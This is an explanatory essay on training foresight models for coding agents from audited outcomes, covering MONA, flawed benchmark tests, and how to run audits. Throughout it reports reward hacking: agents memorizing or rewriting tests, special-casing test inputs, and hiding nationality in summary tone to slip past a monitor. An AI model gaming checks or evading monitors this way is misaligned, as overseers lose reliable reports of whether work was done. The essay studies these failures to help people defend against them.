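# Training Foresight Models on Audited Outcomes Instead of a Hackable Reward

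## What a foresight model learns when its labels can be gamed

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called the agent, by scoring what it does and making the actions that led to high scores more likely. On long tasks, such as fixing a bug in a large program, the score often comes only after dozens of steps and doesn't show which steps helped. A foresight model predicts, from a state and an action, how good the eventual outcome will be. The overseer (the person, team or trusted system that decides what the agent gets rewarded for) can use this prediction to reward each step as the agent takes it.

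A foresight model learns from past episodes, each labeled with how it ended. The easy way to get these labels is from an automated signal, such as a unit test, an AI grader, or a check for some string in the output. But agents find exploits, which are behaviors that earn a good score from the automated signal without doing the intended task. If the labels count exploits as successes, the foresight model learns that the steps leading up to an exploit are valuable, and the agent receives reward for taking them. The proposed fix is to train the model on audited labels, which come from someone checking the outcome carefully without relying on the automated signal. This checking takes a lot of work, so it matters how much damage the automated labels do.

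### Where the labels come from

Researchers mostly call foresight models "process reward models", "critics" or "value models". *AgentPRM* (2025) defines the quantity to predict as the expected probability of future success after the agent takes a given action in a given state. This expectation assumes that the agent follows its policy, its rule for choosing actions, for the rest of the episode. An action that makes an exploit possible therefore has a high value if the agent usually goes on to commit the exploit, and may have no value if it doesn't.

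*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) builds such a model in three stages. First, the agent plays each task several times, and a program averages the rewards that followed each state-action pair across all the episodes containing it. Second, a language model learns to predict these averages. Third, a new policy learns to maximize the predictions at each turn while staying close to the old policy. Three rounds of this raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 64.9% to 88.1% on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores.

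For coding agents, unit tests usually supply the final reward. OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* trained a critic by propagating the test result backward through each trajectory, so that early steps receive some of the credit for a pass. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) lists that critic among the existing ways to give coding agents feedback before a task ends.

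Tests make poor labels because agents can game them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats reward hacking in coding as a special case of the false positive. For example, an agent that fetches the reference fix from the internet passes the tests without solving the problem. In *SpecBench* (2026), coding agents faced 30 tasks ranging from JSON parsers to operating system kernels. Every model could pass all the visible tests on every task, but reward hacking persisted. Some agents memorized the tests in lookup tables instead of writing a real implementation.

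Gamed labels are a different problem from a badly fitted model, although both produce an agent with high reward and poor results. Choudhury encountered a badly fitted model. With a foresight model trained on 10,000 rollouts (episodes played out to the end), the agent's success rate fell from 82% to 70% late in training while the predicted reward kept rising. The agent had found cases where the model predicted badly, which Choudhury suggests happened because there were too few rollouts and the policy drifted away from the training data. More data and fresh retraining help with a badly fitted model but not with gamed labels, because even a perfectly fitted foresight model would still predict the gamed test results.

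### Hacking that takes more than one step

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hacks that need a single undesired step from hacks that need several. In a multi-step hack, at least two of the steps are necessary for the high return.

For example, in one test environment, a language model writes ten test cases for a programming problem and then writes code, which those same test cases grade. A rater model scores the test cases for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. After about 500 training steps, an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had started to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its function returned the input unchanged.

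Writing the soft test is a setup action: an earlier step that earns nothing itself but makes a later exploit possible. The rater pays no more for a soft test than for a searching one. All of the profit comes one step later, when feeble code passes, and ordinary reinforcement learning credits the soft test with that profit. (The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. They think this changed what it explored in subtle ways, so the speed of the slide into hacking may not carry over to other models.)

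### The MONA objective

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and it works by cutting the link between the setup action and the later payoff. At each step *i*, training looks for the policy π that satisfies

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{\pi}\left[\,r^{I}(s_i,\pi(s_i))+r^{A}(s_i,\pi(s_i))\,\right]$$

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the current state, *r<sup>I</sup>* is the immediate reward, and *r<sup>A</sup>* is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning has, in the place of *r<sup>A</sup>*, the expected sum of all the rewards still to come. Under MONA no later reward flows back. The agent can still learn to do things that pay off late, but only if the overseer expected them to pay off.

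In the test-writing environment, both methods received the same rewards at each step. The MONA agent scored lower on the tests it wrote for itself and higher on good tests that the researchers held out. On the sorting problem, for example, it sorted the list.

Farquhar and colleagues also use a causal diagram of the training process to prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by making an action look more useful than it is. MONA also does not help against a hack that fits inside one step, such as code that recognizes the expected test inputs and prints the expected outputs.

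A great deal therefore depends on *r<sup>A</sup>*, the approval signal, though it need not be precise. In a gridworld called Camera Dropbox, where the agent can block a camera and then collect the same reward twice, the researchers added random noise to an ideal approval signal. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a planning horizon at which the agent did the job without hacking. But random noise affects honest steps and setup actions alike. Consistently overrating setup actions is a much worse error, and it usually comes from the outcomes used to build the approval signal.

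### Six ways to build the approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six constructions, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. They differ in how much the approval depends on outcomes the agent achieves. More dependence tends to bring higher measured reward and lower safety.

| Construction | What the approval rests on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcomes with the overseer's policy | The overseer imagines finishing the task personally and judges whether the action would help | Little, but the agent can only learn plans that the overseer could carry out |
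| Overseer's prediction of the action's value | The overseer judges how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent then does | The overseer misjudges a single action; useful steps that the overseer doesn't understand go unrewarded |
| Delegation to a stronger predictor | A prediction market or a research team makes the forecast | The predictor foresees a high reward and does not mention that an exploit produces it |
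| Simulated outcomes with the overseer's policy | The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and the resulting reward counts | The agent nudges the overseer into completing an exploit unawares |
| Simulated outcomes with the agent's policy | The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Every exploit that works in the simulator pays |
| Recreating ordinary reinforcement learning | The episode runs to its end in the real environment and the final reward counts | Everything that can go wrong in ordinary training |

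The main MONA experiments rely on the overseer's prediction of an action's value, and the authors expect this to be the right choice in many cases.

A foresight model trained on realized outcomes has no row of its own, but it belongs in the last two rows because everything it has learned about usefulness comes from earlier episodes in which the agent acted to the end and collected a score. It looks like delegation to a stronger predictor because it rewards each step before seeing what the step led to. It amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with a delay, which shrinks each time somebody retrains the model on fresh episodes. Choudhury's three-stage loop is explicitly a form of policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method.

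A theorem in the MONA paper supports the same conclusion. If the approval equals the value function of some expert policy, then the MONA agent's expected return, meaning its measured reward, is at least as high as that expert's. If the expert is optimal, so is the agent. The paper presents this as good news because it means that short-sighted training need not produce an incompetent agent. But where the measured reward favors exploits, an optimal policy uses them, and approval copied from its value function will teach the MONA agent to use them too.

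The paper warns against all shortcuts of this kind. Approval can come from hand-written rules, human scores, AI raters or long research projects, but it should avoid using "the actual outcome of an agent acting in the world". The paper notes that this rule excludes several published methods for generating step-by-step feedback automatically.

Someone might ignore the warning because foresight is hard without outcomes. An overseer who scores actions before seeing their results has to know which ones will be useful. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move (the 37th) that top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would have scored it low, and only the outcome could have corrected the score. That correction is safe in Go because the rules define winning exactly. The case for outcome labels is only as strong as the definition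 of success behind them, and a unit test defines success much less reliably than the rules of Go do.

### The loan experiment with a frozen policy

An experiment supports this warning. In the Loan Applications task, an agent reads a synthetic request for a $5,000 loan, which states the applicant's nationality, and writes a summary of the relevant factors. In the second step, it accepts or rejects the applicant based only on the summary. Nationality is not supposed to affect the decision. A language model monitor deducts reward if the summary mentions or hints at nationality.

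The dataset is designed to make nationality a better predictor of the label than cash flow. Each application is first labeled "accept" if income exceeds expenses and "reject" if not. A program then flips 30% of these labels at random, and finally makes every accepted applicant Welsh and every rejected applicant English. Nationality therefore always matches the label, while cash flow matches it 70% of the time. A decision that matches the label gets a reward of +1 and any other gets −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

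Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded that ceiling, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. They had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. In one pair of summaries, the same teacher, with $355 a year left after expenses, comes across as low in debt when Welsh and as short of disposable income when English. The monitor's penalty apparently didn't cause this, because in one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that mentions of nationality earned reward, and the agent still hid nationality in the tone.

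Farquhar and colleagues ran a counterfactual test to establish that nationality caused the decisions. They changed the nationality in each application and left everything else the same, including the label that counted as correct. An agent that ignores nationality should score the same after the change. The ordinary agents' scores dropped steeply, while the scores of the MONA agents, whose approval came from the monitor's rating of the summary, stayed close to 0.4.

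The researchers then changed where the approval came from. The agent still wrote a summary, but a frozen policy, one that training leaves unchanged, now read it and made the loan decision. The reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. Optimization stayed myopic. In principle, the design is attractive because the agent no longer gains anything by coordinating with its later self.

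Hacking came back anyway. The agent quickly learned to express nationality through the sentiment of the summary, which influenced the frozen decision-maker. The text showed no sign of nationality, but the counterfactual test showed that the decisions depended on it again. The two-step hack had become a one-step hack because the approval for the summary already included the reward from the decision.

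A separate analysis suggests why this came so easily. The researchers gave the ordinary reinforcement learning agent's summaries to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash model and compared the frozen model's rewards with the agent's own. Early in training the agent had only a small advantage, so its first hack worked on almost any reader. Later it developed a way of writing that it could decode better than the frozen model could.

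A rollout by a frozen policy is one sample of what a foresight model predicts. Choudhury's training targets are averages of such rollouts, played by the previous version of the agent. Fitting a model to these averages saves computation and averages out luck, but it adds no information about which high scores were legitimate. This is the main reason to expect the loan result to carry over.

The evidence is narrow. It comes from a two-step task with a planted shortcut, run on a language model far behind newer ones, and the approval came from actual rollouts. A learned predictor might be too coarse to detect a shift in tone, in which case less of the hack would return. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) has since tested learned approval, but only in that gridworld. Every decision the loan exploit produced also matched the label, and only the way it was reached was illegitimate,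 so it is far from obvious that auditing outcomes would address the MONA paper's warning.

### A worked example with invented numbers

This invented data set describes 10,000 episodes in which a coding agent attempts a task and unit tests grade the result. The tests pass 6,000 episodes. The agent solved the task in 5,100 of these and exploited the tests in the other 900. The tests fail 4,000 episodes, including 200 in which the agent actually solved the task.

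An accepted error is an outcome that the automated signal passes although the agent did not do the task. It can be an exploit or an honest mistake that the tests miss, but this data set leaves out such mistakes to keep the arithmetic simple. The 200 solved episodes that do not pass are rejected successes.

In 1,000 of the episodes, the agent takes a particular setup action, such as editing the configuration file that determines which tests run.

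| Episodes | Pass, solved | Pass, exploit | Fail, in truth solved | Fail, not solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the setup action | 50 | 800 | 0 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Without it | 5,050 | 100 | 200 | 3,650 | 9,000 |
| All | 5,100 | 900 | 200 | 3,800 | 10,000 |

A foresight model trained on the test results learns the pass rate, which is (50 + 800) / 1,000 = 0.85 for episodes with the setup action and (5,050 + 100) / 9,000 = 0.57 for the other episodes. If it were trained on true labels, it would learn 50 / 1,000 = 0.05 for episodes with the setup action and (5,050 + 200) / 9,000 = 0.58 for the others.

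Leakage is the part of a foresight model's value for an action that comes from counting exploits as successes. It is 800 / 1,000 = 0.80 for the setup action and 100 / 9,000 = 0.01 for the rest. An action's value under test labels equals its true value, plus leakage, plus the share of episodes in which the tests accept an honest error, minus the share in which they reject a success. For the setup action, the last two terms are zero, so the value is 0.05 + 0.80 = 0.85. For the other episodes, it is 0.583 + 0.011 − 0.022 = 0.572, which is only 0.011 below the true value because the errors partly cancel.

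The tests give an overall success rate of 60% when the true rate is 53%, a gap that would alarm hardly anyone. But 800 of the 900 exploits follow one setup action, and a foresight model values each action separately. If its predictions serve as the approval in MONA, taking the setup action receives 0.28 more reward than the average of the other episodes, when by the true labels it should receive 0.53 less. Short-sighted optimization doesn't prevent this, because the reward for the setup action already includes the gain from the exploit.

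Suppose training on this reward raises the share of episodes with the setup action from 10% to 50%, while the rates within each row of the table stay the same. The pass rate rises from 60% to 71%, but the share of tasks the agent really solves falls from 53% to 32%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training against automatic checkers, reports the same pattern in a language model, where the checker's reward rose while correctness fell.

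The table cannot show how much harm the setup action itself does. An agent may use it mostly on tasks it could not have solved anyway, in which case part of the gap between 0.05 and 0.58 reflects task difficulty. A foresight model that sees both the state and the action can separate the action's effect from the task's difficulty, given enough episodes of each kind. The leakage of 0.80 is the same either way, because it counts only the exploits that followed the setup action.

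## Checking how often the automated signal is wrong

The invented data set recorded whether the agent really solved each task, which no training log does. A real overseer sees only that 60% of the episodes passed the tests. Before paying for audited labels, the overseer needs to know roughly how many of the passes and how many of the failures are wrong, and which actions came before these errors. Sometimes this check will show that the tests are good enough.

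### What each error does to a value estimate

Accepted errors raise an action's value and rejected successes lower it, but the harm depends on where they fall. Suppose the tests pass a fixed share *a* of all unsolved episodes and fail a fixed share *b* of all solved ones, whatever the agent did along the way. An action with true value *V* then gets the value

$$V_{\text{test}}=a+(1-a-b)\,V$$

As long as *a* + *b* is below 1, better actions still get higher values, and only the gaps between them shrink. In the invented data set, *a* is 900 / 4,700 ≈ 0.19 and *b* is 200 / 5,300 ≈ 0.04. If these errors had fallen at random, the setup action would have had a value of 0.23 and the other episodes 0.64, so the foresight model would still have steered the agent away from the setup action. With the same overall error rates, the setup action instead had a value of 0.85 and the other episodes 0.57,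 because most of the exploits followed the setup action.

This may partly explain why researchers disagree about how much faulty checkers matter. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts. In one, reinforcement learning tolerates wrongly accepted answers, and any hacking was already present in the model. In the other, training amplifies the hacking. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that studies of tolerance usually flip verdicts at random and redraw the flips on every attempt, so the noise averages out. A real test suite, by contrast, accepts the same wrong program every time.

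Honest mistakes and exploits get the same label, but they probably distort a foresight model differently. An honest mistake tends to follow the same steps as an honest success, such as reading the code and writing a plausible fix, so it inflates the value of ordinary work fairly evenly. An exploit mainly inflates the value of the actions that set it up.

When tests reject correct solutions, the damage is harder to notice. If a task's tests reject every reasonable solution, all actions on that task have a value of zero, and the foresight model learns nothing about which ones help. If the tests accept only solutions that match some unstated detail, the model learns to assign higher value to guessing that detail. When honest work cannot pass, an exploit may be the only behavior that scores.

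### Correct work that the tests reject

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which an agent fixes a reported problem in a real software project and hidden tests grade the fix. Experts had already screened the tasks for unfair tests when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examined 138 that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. In another 18.8%, they checked for functions that the task description never mentioned. For example, one test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name would crash the test.

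OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model often failed them, and such tasks are more likely to be ones where correct solutions are wrongly marked as failures. The share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark is therefore probably lower. But even if the other 362 tasks had no flaws, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

Training sets usually get less scrutiny than benchmarks. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of about 2,400 training tasks. Two language models from different companies judged whether each requirement in the tests that decide if the problem is fixed was fair. When either model suspected a requirement was unfair, coding agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the task description but differed from the reference fix on that point. A task counted as flawed only if its tests rejected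 a reasonable alternative. By this standard, 55% of 2,001 tasks were flawed.

Most of the flawed tasks looked hard. In the sample used for training, 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. When the researchers added the missing requirement to a task's description, the model passed an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts. On one task, adding a single sentence raised the number of passes from zero to seven.

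Dropping the tasks that the model never solves, a common shortcut, did not help much. The training method learns only from differences between attempts at the same task, so tasks that failed all eight attempts already had no effect on training. The filter kept the flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved, and the model continued to learn from them. Models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on the same number of original tasks, matched for difficulty.

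Wrong labels on the never-solved tasks affect a foresight model more than they affect this training method, because the model learns directly from the labels. If eight attempts are wrongly labeled as failures, the model trains on eight examples of actions that appear useless.

### Wrong work that the tests accept

Published figures on accepted errors measure either the share of tasks whose tests could accept a wrong solution or the share of passing solutions that are wrong. Only the second measures how inaccurate the labels are.

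Rajan (2026) measured both in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*. For the first, language models tried to write patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks that would pass the tests without fixing the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. Because the tests were the same, the success rate depends on the attacker as much as on the tests, and it will rise as attackers improve.

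Repairing the tests lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. OpenAI had recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, which took 404 hours of engineers' time, according to Rajan. Rajan's attacker then beat 23 of 100 sampled tasks in the repaired version, with one attempt at each.

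The share of passes that are wrong is usually smaller, but it varies a great deal:

| Passing solutions | Share found wrong | Basis for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1,854 distinct patches for audited SWE-Gym tasks, from Zhang and colleagues | 26.1% | Two models call the patch wrong, and a script shows that it breaks something that worked before |
| 873 episodes used to train the agent SWE-agent-LM-32B, from Rajan | 6.9% | The patch and the reference fix behave differently on a case in the task description, and a model judges the patch wrong |
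| 485 episodes used to train the agent R2EGym-32B, from Rajan | 5.4% | The same |
| 4,487 benchmark runs checked by the tool TestJack, cited by Rajan | 34.4% | The patch fails a new test that the reference fix passes |

These figures could be too high or too low. The SWE-Gym audit could not classify another 37.3% of the patches, and its check could not catch incomplete fixes. But when two of the researchers independently reviewed 15 patches that the audit had labeled wrong, one agreed with the audit on only 10 and the other on only 12. In Rajan's first set, 19.4% of the patches behaved differently from the reference fix on a case in the task description, but the reviewing model classified most of these differences as harmless. A second model's review put the share of wrong fixes at up to 10.5%, and no person labeled any of these cases.

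That set includes both exploits and honest mistakes. One patch looked for the exact path that the test would check and treated it as a special case. Another detected the random numbers that the test would generate and returned answers from a prepared table. A third loaded only 400 of the 589 components it was supposed to load, which may have been carelessness. All of them passed and served as examples of good work for another model.

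Wrong answers that pass by accident may do little harm at these rates. Zhang trained small models on 250 short programming tasks, once with the original tests (about three per task) as the reward and once with roughly a hundred generated tests per task. Many wrong programs passed the original tests, but after 400 training steps the two groups of models differed by only 0.20 percentage points on new tasks. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow during training, and the untrained models already made much the same mistakes. In the SWE-Gym study, new tests that caught a quarter of the wrong patches also made no detectable difference to the trained models' scores.

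Both findings come from training an agent directly on test results, without a foresight model in between. Zhang's models also had at most 1.5 billion parameters and solved each task in one step. The findings are some reason to worry less about scattered mistakes, but they provide little evidence about an agent that has found an exploit.

### How exploit rates change with the setup and with training

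Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests in ordinary coding tasks to contradict the task description, for instance by altering one expected output, so every pass is an exploit. They instructed the agent to stop and point out such conflicts instead of coding around them. When one expected output was altered, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench and 2.9% of similar tasks based on LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote a function that counted its own calls so that it could return two different outputs for the same input.

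The rates depended heavily on the setup. On one group of the LiveCodeBench tasks, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. Hiding the tests brought exploits on the SWE-bench tasks close to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable versions. These rates show how an agent may behave when honest work cannot pass, a situation that the audits of rejected successes suggest is common. They don't estimate how many passes in a normal training run are exploits, because an agent on a normal task can often pass honestly.

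Exploits can also become much more frequent during training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a task where anyone can measure this exactly. The agent has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It can edit both the file containing the problem and the file containing the test. The automated signal is whether the test passes. The true reward, which training never uses, is whether the expression solves the original problem. An exploit is any attempt that passes the test without solving the original problem.

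The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini model and kept those that passed the test, a common way to clean training data. About 1.2% of the kept solutions were exploits. They trained several smaller models to imitate all the kept solutions, then trained them further by reinforcement learning with the test as the reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to exploit the test from reinforcement learning alone. When imitation came first, it ended up exploiting the test in 96.3% of its attempts, nearly always by rewriting the test so that it passes everything. Not every model did this, and Llama-3.1-8B's exploit rate stayed close to zero.

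For a foresight model, an error rate soon goes out of date, because the value of a setup action depends on how often the agent goes on to commit the exploit.

### Why training logs cannot settle the question

A training run can produce millions of test verdicts, while auditors may check a few hundred. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin prove three limits on finding exploits by analyzing the logs instead.

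Let *R*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if the automatic checker accepts response *y* to prompt *x*, and 0 otherwise. Let *c*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if the response is correct, and 0 otherwise. The training record contains all prompts, responses and verdicts, and the model's parameters and gradients at every step, but no other information about correctness. The overseer therefore does not know *c*, and many assignments of correctness fit the record. For simplicity, the paper assumes that the checker accepts every correct response, so an assignment fits if it marks only accepted responses as correct.

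A monitor that reads only the training record cannot tell whether any accepted responses are wrong. Suppose the same training run, with the same initial model and random choices, takes place in two worlds, one where every accepted response is correct and one where some are wrong. The first prompt and response are identical in both. The checker does not consult *c*, so its verdict and the resulting model update are identical too. The same holds at every later step, so the two records never differ. The monitor must therefore raise the alarm in both worlds or in neither, and its chance of catching real errors equals its chance of a false alarm.

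**Identifying which accepted responses are wrong.** It does not help to know that errors exist. Take any assignment *c*<sub>1</sub> under which the model produces both correct responses and accepted errors, and swap the two groups:

$$c_2(x,y)=R(x,y)-c_1(x,y)$$

Every accepted response that is correct under one assignment is wrong under the other. Both assignments again produce the same record, so the monitor makes the same judgment about each accepted response under both, and that judgment is false under one of them. If the monitor uses randomness, its error probabilities under the two assignments add up to 1, so under at least one of them it does no better than a coin toss. In the invented data set, the log contains 6,000 passes, which are as consistent with 5,100 solved tasks and 900 exploits as with 900 solved tasks and 5,100 exploits.

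**Reducing errors without losing correct answers.** Let *p<sub>G</sub>* be the probability that the model gives a correct response and *p<sub>H</sub>* the probability that it gives an accepted error, both under *c*<sub>1</sub>. A safe correction to training should make *p<sub>H</sub>* fall and should not make *p<sub>G</sub>* fall. Under *c*<sub>2</sub> the two quantities trade places, so the same correction would have to satisfy both of these lines, where a dot means the rate of change:

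$$\text{under }c_1:\quad \dot p_H<0,\quad \dot p_G\ge 0$$

$$\text{under }c_2:\quad \dot p_G<0,\quad \dot p_H\ge 0$$

No correction can do that. The result also covers familiar safeguards such as penalizing the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself. The penalty limits how far the model moves, but it doesn't depend on which responses are correct, so it cannot guarantee that the model moves in the right direction.

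The proofs assume that the checker and the mix of prompts stay fixed throughout training, and the third proof also treats training as a smooth process. The proofs also assume that the checker accepts every correct response, but without this assumption, all the assignments they use still fit the record, along with others.

Most importantly, these limits apply only to guarantees. To be guaranteed, a monitor must work under every assignment that fits the verdicts, including those in which deleting the tests counts as fixing the bug. Anyone who understands the task would dismiss such assignments, and according to the paper, knowledge of the task can rule out enough assignments that the proofs no longer apply. A person who recognizes an exploit in a logged response is using this kind of knowledge, which more verdicts from the same checker don't provide.

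*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) shows that a little knowledge of the task can reveal when a checker has passed a wrong answer. Models saw descriptions of several trains, some heading east and some west, and had to find a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". The checker tested only whether the rule sorted the given trains correctly, so some models passed by listing the eastbound trains by name. A general rule should still work if the trains have different names, so the researchers renamed them and checked each answer again. The lists failed this second check, while the real rules still passed. On the 250 hardest tasks, GPT-5 nano gave a real rule 3% of the time and passed with an open or disguised list on 184 tasks.

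They also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with each checker. With the original checker, a gap between the two scores opened about halfway through training and reached roughly 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero.

Most tasks don't have such a test, so someone has to look at the outcomes. Even a brief look can be informative. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, a language model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, and the checker compared only the last two digits. By the end of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the responses but only 2.2% were correct, so anyone who knew the rules would have noticed the problem after reading a handful of them.

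### Running a pilot audit

A pilot audit should use finished episodes from the agent that will supply the foresight model's training data, run with the same prompts, tools and access to the tests. Cheating rates in *ImpossibleBench* varied widely between setups, which is a good reason not to use an error rate measured in a different one.

Passes and failures need separate random samples. In the invented data set, a sample of 100 passes would include about 14 with the setup action, and about 13 of these would be exploits. One or two of the other 86 would also be exploits. A sample of this size would be enough to reveal the problem. A sample of 100 failures would include about five tasks the agent had actually solved. Some tasks that the agent never solves should also be checked, because many such tasks in SWE-Gym were flawed.

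For each pass, the auditor decides whether the agent solved the task, made an honest mistake or used an exploit, or marks the case as undetermined if the evidence is insufficient. For an exploit, the auditor also notes the earliest step that made it possible, because the pilot's error rate alone cannot show which actions the foresight model will overvalue.

Quick checks before training can show where the automated signal is likely to be wrong. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This count predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80). On tasks with at least one such failure, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the others. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the checker, which means feeding it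 large numbers of odd or broken answers to see which it accepts.

Such checks tend to overcount errors, so the cases they flag need confirming. Zhang examined the 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the larger test set and found that only 47.57% were actually wrong, down from 68.84% under an earlier version of the judging rules. Many of the others had failed because of defects in the larger test set. Rajan ran into a similar problem. When the attacker could not see the reference fix, 31% of the patches it offered as successful exploits were the reference fix.

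The case for replacing the labels is strongest when a cluster of exploits follows an action that the agent could take more often, especially if correct labels would reverse the ranking of that action and its alternatives. This holds even when the overall error rate is low. The case is weaker when the errors are scattered honest mistakes, and adding tests may be less work. If the signal rejects successful attempts, the first remedy is clearer task descriptions or fairer tests. Audited labels can also correct these errors, but only if the auditors check failures as well as passes.

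If all the exploits use the same flaw, such as a test file that the agent can edit, the overseer should fix it first. This protects future episodes, but the old ones still have the wrong labels, and a foresight model trained on them will still assign a high value to the setup action.

A pilot that finds no exploits justifies keeping the automated labels for now. If 1.2% of passes are exploits, as in the filtered data for *Countdown-Code*, a random sample of 100 passes will contain none about 30% of the time. The agent also changes as it trains on the foresight model's rewards, so the overseer should repeat the audit whenever the foresight model is trained on new episodes.

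## Carrying out an audit that yields a trustworthy outcome label

An audited label is useful only if the auditor can recognize exploits that got past the automated signal. This can be harder than ordinary code review, because training has already favored work that looks finished to a checker. A good audit therefore relies on evidence that the agent could not influence. The overseer also measures how often the auditors still mislabel outcomes.

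### Deciding in advance what counts as success

Someone who knows the task writes down the success criteria before anyone looks at the agent's work, because a person who reads the solution first may write criteria that fit it. Writing the criteria early also exposes vague tasks. If two experts can't agree on what "fixed" means, the task description needs to be clarified before anyone audits the outcomes.

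The criteria must specify how much else matters besides whether the code works. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing fixes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, even after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions. The agents had no chance to respond to review comments, as a human developer would. "A maintainer would merge this" is a much stricter standard than "this passes the tests", and a foresight model trained on it will rate different steps highly. An overseer could reasonably choose either standard, or one in between, but all the auditors must use the same one.

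FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, shows how detailed a standard for merging can be. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote tasks for their own projects and spent more than 40 hours on each task. They marked some criteria as blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse a change that failed one. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted sum of the criteria it meets.

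Several kinds of check apply these criteria. Hidden tests check the code's behavior. If the agent wrote its own tests, the grader runs them on the original, broken code. They should fail there, because a test that passes doesn't detect the bug. Scope checks limit which files the agent may change and by how much. A language model reviews style and design. Another adapts the hidden tests to the function names the agent chose, so that a correct solution doesn't fail just because its names differ from those in the tests, as some did in SWE-bench Verified.

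Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) keeps this method and has 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which covers unstated conditions that an agent should infer. For example, if the reported bug also exists in a parallel part of the code, the agent has to fix it there too. The best model at release, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%.

Cognition also audited the reference solutions. In 80% of the tasks, the final reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and reviewers often found subtle edge cases in the merged version. An auditor should therefore not define success as agreement with the merged fix.

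The maintainers' judgment went into the criteria, which programs and language models then apply without a maintainer reading each agent's solution. That makes the grading repeatable, but if an overseer used it as a training reward, the agent could exploit it like any other automated signal. Criteria like these are a good starting point for an auditor who also looks for problems they don't cover.

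### Examining one outcome

The auditor should not know whether the automated signal passed the outcome, because someone who knows that the tests passed may stop looking sooner. If the audit queue contains only passes, the auditor can infer the score, so the queue needs some failures too. The agent's log usually shows test results, so the auditor should examine the final state and write down a provisional verdict before opening the log.

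The auditor should also read the agent's closing summary last. Farquhar and colleagues note that letting an agent explain its action before the overseer scores it can make single-step reward hacking more likely, and a persuasive summary of a finished task could have the same effect.

The auditor then reruns the work in a clean environment, which should contain none of the agent's running processes or cached results. The auditor takes a fresh copy of the project as it was before the agent started and applies the agent's changes to the source code, but keeps the original tests and configuration. If the solution works only in the agent's environment, the auditor has to find out why. The agent may have tampered with something, or it may have installed a package that the solution legitimately needs.

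The auditor next runs checks that the agent never saw. A fixed set of hidden tests is a good start, but if the results feed into training, an agent can gradually learn what those tests reward. The auditor should therefore also read the solution and write a few new checks for whatever looks suspicious. For example, if the code treats one file path as a special case, the auditor tries another path.

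Finally, the auditor reads the log from start to finish. An agent that downloaded the reference fix and an agent that worked it out leave the same final state, so the auditor can distinguish them only by reading the log. The criteria must specify in advance whether a downloaded fix counts. The log also shows whether the agent edited tests, opened files with expected outputs, or abandoned an honest attempt after it failed.

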